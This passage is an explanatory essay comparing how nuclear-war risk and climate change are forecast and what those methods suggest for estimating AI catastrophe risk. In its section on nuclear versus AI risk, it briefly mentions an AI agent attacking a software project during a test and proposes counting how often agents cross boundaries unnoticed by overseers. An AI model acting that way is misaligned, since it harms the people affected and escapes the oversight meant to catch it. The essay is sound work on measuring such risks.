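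Williams and colleagues learned more by asking how particular events would change the forecasts. The median expert gave a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a year by 2030, and said this would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 3.1. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan had a 25% chance and would multiply the risk by 2.3. The figures below are for an imaginary expert who holds all these median views and is consistent. (The multipliers come from smaller groups of experts, so the real medians need not fit together this neatly.)

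| Event by 2030 | Estimate now | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 5% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

Observers can easily tell whether either event has happened, so forecasts like these let them say in advance what would count as a rise in the risk, but the forecasts don't show that the multipliers are right. Some events that sound alarming would hardly change the estimates. The median participant would not change their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion, and about 15% of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might prompt governments to take more precautions.

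The experts and superforecasters differed fivefold about the level of risk but agreed fairly well about how much policy could reduce it. The median expert thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. This supports the National Academies' preference for comparisons, although these estimates of the policies' effect are still only opinions.

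### Why the estimates can differ so widely

Medians can hide how much forecasters disagree. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London during the following month. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%.

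Carnegie Endowment ran three workshops in 2024 to find out whether such disagreement was typical. They covered crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China, and 36 experts took part, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters. In each workshop they considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would pass from one stage to the next:

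- 100 further deaths
- a nuclear alert by the US adversary
- the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region
- US use of a nuclear weapon
- a nuclear attack by the adversary on a US state.

Participants could also account for a crisis skipping stages. Their estimates of the chance that one of the crises with China would reach the last stage differed by 20 orders of magnitude.

Part of that difference comes from multiplying five estimates, which magnifies disagreements as it does in Carlsmith's chain. If one person gives each step a 10% chance and another gives each step 1%, their estimates of the overall risk are one in 100,000 and one in ten billion. The Carnegie Endowment also doubts that extremely small estimates really differ, since one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion both mean that the person thinks it won't happen. Even so, the estimates differed too much to show whether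 a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China or Russia.

The experts also disagreed about how a war would unfold. In every scenario, they chose at least five different paths as the most likely. Yet their estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that a crisis ending in an attack on a US state would have followed the path each expert considered most likely. The experts were more confident in these estimates than in discussion, where most of them had stressed how unpredictable escalation would be. Specialists' and forecasters' estimates did not differ systematically.

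Governments use such numbers despite these problems. In autumn 2022, US intelligence reportedly judged that if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The Russian troops withdrew before they were encircled, so nobody can tell whether 50% was a good estimate. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that intelligence agencies give leaders the range of individual estimates along with any agreed figure.

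### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known published trend in nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that the journal's Science and Security Board sets the clock each year after consulting sponsors, who include eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever been to midnight.

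The Doomsday Clock records a judgement by well-informed people, not a measurement. Scouras points out that nobody has defined its scale, so five minutes to midnight need not mean twice the danger of ten, and the move from 89 to 85 seconds doesn't mean that the risk rose by 4% or 5%. The board's members may also want to promote particular policies. And because the board changes the clock only occasionally, it can miss short periods of extreme danger. For example, the Cuban missile crisis happened during a period when the clock showed the danger falling.

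Scouras nevertheless thinks the clock has followed broad changes in international tension. It has become harder to interpret since 2007, when the board began to include other dangers. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons for the latest move, which was four seconds. Readers can't tell how much each contributed, so the clock is no longer a clear indicator of nuclear risk, and it has never been a clear indicator of AI risk.

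### How the AI problem differs

The 2022 tournament asked the same questions about nuclear weapons and AI. The nuclear figures below come from 13 nuclear specialists and 88 superforecasters.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 2 |
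| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups were much closer on nuclear catastrophe, for which there is some experience, than on AI catastrophe. But their estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war differed by almost as large a factor as their estimates for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the gap on nuclear extinction may reflect disagreement about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

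Scientists partly understand the effects of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out over 1,000 nuclear tests and studied blast and cratering closely. According to Scouras, scientists are much less certain about fires, nuclear winter and the electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment. In 1962, 17 years after Hiroshima, a test produced an unexpectedly large pulse and gradually destroyed satellites in low orbit. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to estimate its likelihood with even less knowledge of how it would happen.

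States also have a limited number of nuclear weapons, which outsiders can roughly count. AI chips can be counted too, but anyone can copy an open-weight model, and a change in training can make the same chips far more useful. Even a good count may not measure the risk. The US and Russian arsenals are much smaller than at their Cold War peak, yet the Doomsday Clock is closer to midnight than it was then. Scouras doubts that analysts can say whether cutting arsenals makes people safer, because smaller arsenals might make war less destructive but more likely.

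Nuclear crises are useful as partial data because nearly everyone accepts that a nuclear war could begin with one. People don't agree on what AI incidents could lead to. When an AI agent attacks a software project during a test, some people see an early stage of losing control, while others see a badly designed test. Until they agree on which incidents are steps toward catastrophe, they can't agree on how many have already occurred.

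The greatest difference is how quickly the technology changes. States have had thermonuclear weapons and long-range missiles since the 1950s, so a false alarm from 1980 is still evidence about false alarms today. The relevant record for AI begins only when systems become capable of causing a catastrophe. If that happened two years ago, the absence of a catastrophe since then shows only that a constant annual risk is probably below 78%, and the rule of succession gives a 25% risk for the next year. If it hasn't happened yet, there is no relevant record, and the rule gives 50% for the first year. These figures depend almost entirely on the starting assumption, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates of the risk.

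### Which methods transfer

Counting years without a catastrophe therefore doesn't transfer to AI, but scenario models do if modellers give a range for every step and don't treat the frequency in a small sample as the true frequency. Nuclear analysts have had the most success with steps that an organisation can observe repeatedly, such as false alarms. The AI equivalents might be how often an agent crosses a boundary and how often human overseers notice.

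Near-miss records could be more useful for AI than they have been for nuclear war, because computers can log everything an AI agent does, while historians have to reconstruct what a submarine crew said during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. But companies, like governments, have reasons to hide embarrassing incidents, so the records would be reliable only if outsiders could inspect the logs. Analysts would also have to agree in advance on how to grade incidents. Otherwise they would argue about how close each one came to catastrophe, as people still do about the missile crisis.

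Conditional forecasts also transfer well to AI, and participants in the 2023 debate about AI already used them to look for early signs of danger. Forecasters should publish the spread of their answers as well as the median. They should also ask which precautions would reduce the risk most, since people who disagree about the size of the risk may agree about the precautions. A government could regularly assess each leading AI developer, as Strategic Command does for each nuclear adversary. To avoid the blind spots in Strategic Command's assessment, the government would have to include accidents and new technologies, and let outside experts review the method.

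## How climate forecasting compares

Climate scientists can measure the trend they forecast. Several independent groups have used thermometer readings going back to 1850 to produce records of the global average temperature. A physical theory links that temperature to its causes, so scientists can also project it into conditions that nobody has yet experienced. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, have a few dozen near misses to learn from, and they disagree about what most of them show.

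### From emissions to temperature

When people burn coal, oil and gas, they release carbon dioxide. Oceans and plants absorb roughly half of it, and the rest builds up in the air, where it traps heat. Scientists call the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Each doubling of the concentration adds about the same forcing, 3.7 watts, so the eventual warming is roughly

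ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and S is the climate sensitivity, meaning the eventual warming from one doubling.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, puts S at about 3°C. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, represents its assessment with 841 versions of a simple climate model, and the middle 90% of them run from 2.0 to 5.1°C. The concentration is now about one and a half times its pre-industrial level, which is 0.58 of a doubling. That would eventually cause 1.8°C of warming if S is 3°C, or between 1.2 and 3.0°C across the range. (Other gases add to the warming, and some air pollution offsets part of it.)

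Projections of future warming depend on three uncertain quantities: how much carbon dioxide people will emit, how much of it will stay in the air, and how strongly the climate will respond. Physics and long records reduce the uncertainty about the last two but do little to reduce it for emissions.

### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observed temperatures, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

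A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modeller misjudged future emissions. To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing and compared it with the real world:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known failure on the simpler test was a 1988 projection by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues. The scenario they considered most plausible projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. After adjusting for that, the scenario projected about a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the margin of error.

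The second test also shows that some projections were partly right by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Most of the 17 projections overestimated how fast carbon dioxide would build up, some by as much as a factor of two.

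Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69, and every projection scored above 0. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical participant failed to beat a no-change rule. This comparison slightly favors the climate models, because a no-change rule does badly when temperatures keep rising. A rule that extends the past trend is usually harder to beat, but it would have failed in the early 1970s, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades. The models projected that this trend would reverse, which the temperature record alone did not suggest. People who extrapolate AI time horizons or chip sales have no theory comparable to the one behind the climate models for predicting when a trend will change.

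The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* updates the comparison by plotting some of the same projections against a newer temperature record that runs to 2020.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC reports uncertainty on two scales. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far different lines of evidence agree. The IPCC can therefore say that the evidence points to an outcome but is thin.

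Most AI forecasts give only a probability, which is why Lohn proposed reporting belief and plausibility as well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite work that separates a probability from the confidence it deserves. They judge that forecasts of AI catastrophe do poorly on two of the three dimensions of confidence in that work, a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. These are close to the two things that IPCC authors consider when they rate their confidence. By the IPCC's standard, the tournament experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI would carry low or very low confidence.

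### Scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists mostly use scenarios rather than probabilities for future emissions. Each scenario describes one way that emissions might develop, and scientists calculate the warming that would follow. They replace the set every few years. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, *Geoscientific Model Development*, April 2026) presents the latest set, which has seven scenarios. The table shows four of them, with the warming that Hausfather calculated in September from the final emissions data. The other three change course partway through the century.

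| Scenario | What it assumes | Warming by 2100 (middle 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Low | Governments aim to stay likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The range within the High scenario is 1.8°C wide, and the central estimates for the High and Very low scenarios differ by 1.7°C. Uncertainty about the climate's response therefore matters about as much as the choice of scenario.

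Van Vuuren and colleagues require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its chance of happening is not negligible. They know of attempts to assign probabilities to emissions, but think these depend on judgements that other researchers don't widely share. They also warn that plausibility is subjective and that the real future could fall outside the range of scenarios.

Climate researchers have just lowered the top of their range of plausible emissions scenarios. The highest scenario in the previous set, SSP5-8.5, would have led to about 4.7°C of warming by 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. The new High scenario has about half the cumulative emissions of SSP5-8.5. According to Hausfather, this is the first time in four generations of scenarios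 that the top of the range has come down.

The scientists had revised a judgement about what people might do, and the physics connecting emissions to warming had not changed. Some people still took the revision as an admission of error, including President Trump, who wrote that the UN's top climate committee had just admitted its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* calls his claim false.

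It is harder to say how much of the fall reflects real progress. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the predecessor of SSP5-8.5 stood at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy, but many people came to treat it as "business as usual". The new Medium scenario is about 1.7°C cooler than the old worst case, but they estimate that better policy and technology account for only about 0.7°C of this. The rest is there because the old worst case was never the most likely outcome. Comparing only the two headline figures would overstate the fall in expected warming by more than a factor of two.

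The episode also shows the danger of publishing scenarios without probabilities, because readers will supply their own. The chance that warming will exceed 4°C by 2150 is about 60% under the High scenario and about 25% under the Medium scenario. A reader who assumes that the High scenario will happen would put the chance at about 60%, while one who gives it a 10% chance and the Medium scenario 90% would put it at about 29%.

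### Forecasting green technology

Emissions scenarios need assumptions about technology, and forecasters have underestimated some technologies and overestimated others. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* lists unexpectedly fast growth in renewable energy among the reasons for lowering the top scenario. Results from the Forecasting Research Institute show that participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much of two other technologies.

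| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on all three technologies. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. An expert's accuracy on one technology may therefore be weak evidence of their accuracy on another.

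In Low-to-negative, one of the seven scenarios, machines capture about 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2100. That is 1.6 million times as much as in 2024, so capture would have to double about every 3.7 years for the rest of the century. With good physics, we can work out how much cooling this would bring, but not whether anyone will build the machines.

### From warming to collapse

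Climate scientists face much the same difficulty as AI forecasters when they move from forecasting warming to forecasting the end of civilisation. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the possibility that warming could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic".

The range for climate sensitivity extends further above 3°C than below it, and *Climate Endgame* describes warming as having a "fat tail" of unlikely but extreme outcomes. Damage probably grows faster than temperature, which makes those outcomes even worse. If damage rose with the square of warming, for example, then compared with a sensitivity of 3°C, one of 5.1°C would cause nearly three times as much damage and one of 2°C almost half as much. An analyst who considered only the central estimate would therefore underestimate the average damage.

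Sceptics reply that economists have tried to add up the damage from warming and found nothing close to collapse. A model by Takakura and colleagues includes crop yields, hunger, deaths from heat, lost working hours, energy and flooding. It projects losses below about a tenth of world output in 2100, even with more than 4°C of warming. If incomes would otherwise have tripled by then, a loss of a tenth would leave people 2.7 times as rich as today. Burke and colleagues estimate a much larger loss, about a quarter, which would still leave people more than twice as rich.

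But such models leave out war and mass migration, the most likely routes to a collapse, so they can't estimate how likely a collapse is. The sceptics reply that wars and migrations need a cause, so if the direct damage is small, its consequences are probably small too. That is reasonable for most consequences, but a small change in the risk of something very destructive can matter a great deal. The median nuclear expert in the 2024 survey put the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe at about 0.25%. If warming raised that to 0.3%, the chance of a catastrophe over fifty years would rise from about 12% to 14%. This increase is hypothetical, because nobody has measured whether warming has any such effect.

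The new emissions scenarios have the same gap. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked modellers to leave out all damage from climate change because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. So even in the High scenario, the world economy develops as if 3.3°C of warming did no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement of what is plausible depends on this assumption, especially at the high end.

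Forecasts of climate catastrophe rest on a long chain of measured steps before they reach the unmeasured part, which comes much earlier in forecasts of AI catastrophe. Researchers can count computing power and test some capabilities, but nobody can write an equation, like the one for warming, that relates capability to harm. AI risk also has no measure equivalent to temperature. Researchers who disagree about climate collapse can still agree that the world has warmed, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe often can't agree on whether anything has gone wrong yet.

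### A world without precautions

To say how much a precaution reduces a risk, an analyst has to describe the world without it. In a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Malcolm Sharpe argued that AI has no such baseline because developers improve safety as they build. Sharpe contrasted AI with asteroids, for which the right baseline leaves out human action. If the baseline included people who were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of disaster would be zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect one. A baseline without human action can't be used for AI, which wouldn't exist without it.

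Sharpe thinks forecasters avoid this problem by imagining an unrealistic world in which capability grows but safety does not improve. The problem also affects surveys. Experts in the Delphi study answered questions about the risks if nobody acts to reduce them, but each expert had to decide what "nobody acts" meant, so their answers may describe quite different worlds.

Climate science does not fully escape the problem, although Sharpe thinks it does because cutting emissions is easy to separate from ordinary business. Hausfather, Peters and Forster call the world without climate policy "inherently unknowable". Solar power became cheap partly because Germany and Japan subsidised it and China invested heavily, so nobody can say what solar panels would cost today if governments had ignored the climate. Emissions also varied widely across scenarios without climate policy, and some were as low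 as those in RCP4.5, a scenario with roughly as much warming as current policies now imply.

The new set of climate scenarios has none without climate policy. Its Medium scenario keeps the policies that governments had put in place by 2025 and excludes their unfulfilled promises. Anyone can look up what the scenario assumes, though it is not a forecast, since policies will change. AI forecasters could similarly assume that the safeguards and laws in force on a stated date stay the same, and ask what would happen if capability kept growing. They would still have to decide whether a better-behaved model counts as a safer product or a new safeguard, but they could write that decision down so that everyone answered the same question.

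### What an AI counterpart would measure

Scenarios, separate confidence ratings and regular assessments don't depend on physics, so AI researchers could adopt all three. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already uses scenarios for slow and rapid AI progress. These scenarios vary only the speed of progress, but much of the disagreement is about safeguards. A fuller set would combine each speed with safeguards that weaken, stay the same or improve. The International AI Safety Report could attach a confidence rating to each of its main findings.

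The measurements are harder to copy. The table suggests rough counterparts to the steps in the climate chain.

| Climate | AI counterpart | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Computing power and the number of agents at work | Good estimates for chips, little on use |
| Concentration | What the systems in use can do | Test scores, with wide error bars for the best systems |
| Warming | Serious failures per million hours of use, with safeguards on | Almost nothing public |
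| Damage | Deaths and financial losses | Scattered incident reports |

If developers published the figures in the third row, researchers could estimate how the failure rate changes each time capability doubles. That estimate would be the nearest thing to a climate sensitivity for AI, provided the failures they counted were valid signs of danger. Even then, the relationship between capability and failure might not stay constant. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2100 the same way it does now, but a new training method could make next year's AI systems fail in ways this year's never did.

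An AI assessment would also have to move much faster. Climate modellers run a new set of scenarios every six or seven years, and their previous set was several years out of date before the IPCC finished using it. If AI time horizons double every four months, they double 18 times in six years, growing by a factor of about 260,000, so a scenario written at the start would be useless long before the end.

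Forecasts of AI capabilities can be tested sooner than climate forecasts because capabilities change so quickly that a year or two can be enough. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 climate projection out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to tell warming from natural variation. If AI forecasters also stated how much computing power and what safeguards they were assuming, reviewers could tell whether a forecast failed because of its theory or its assumptions about investment, much as Hausfather and colleagues separated errors in climate models from wrong assumptions about emissions.
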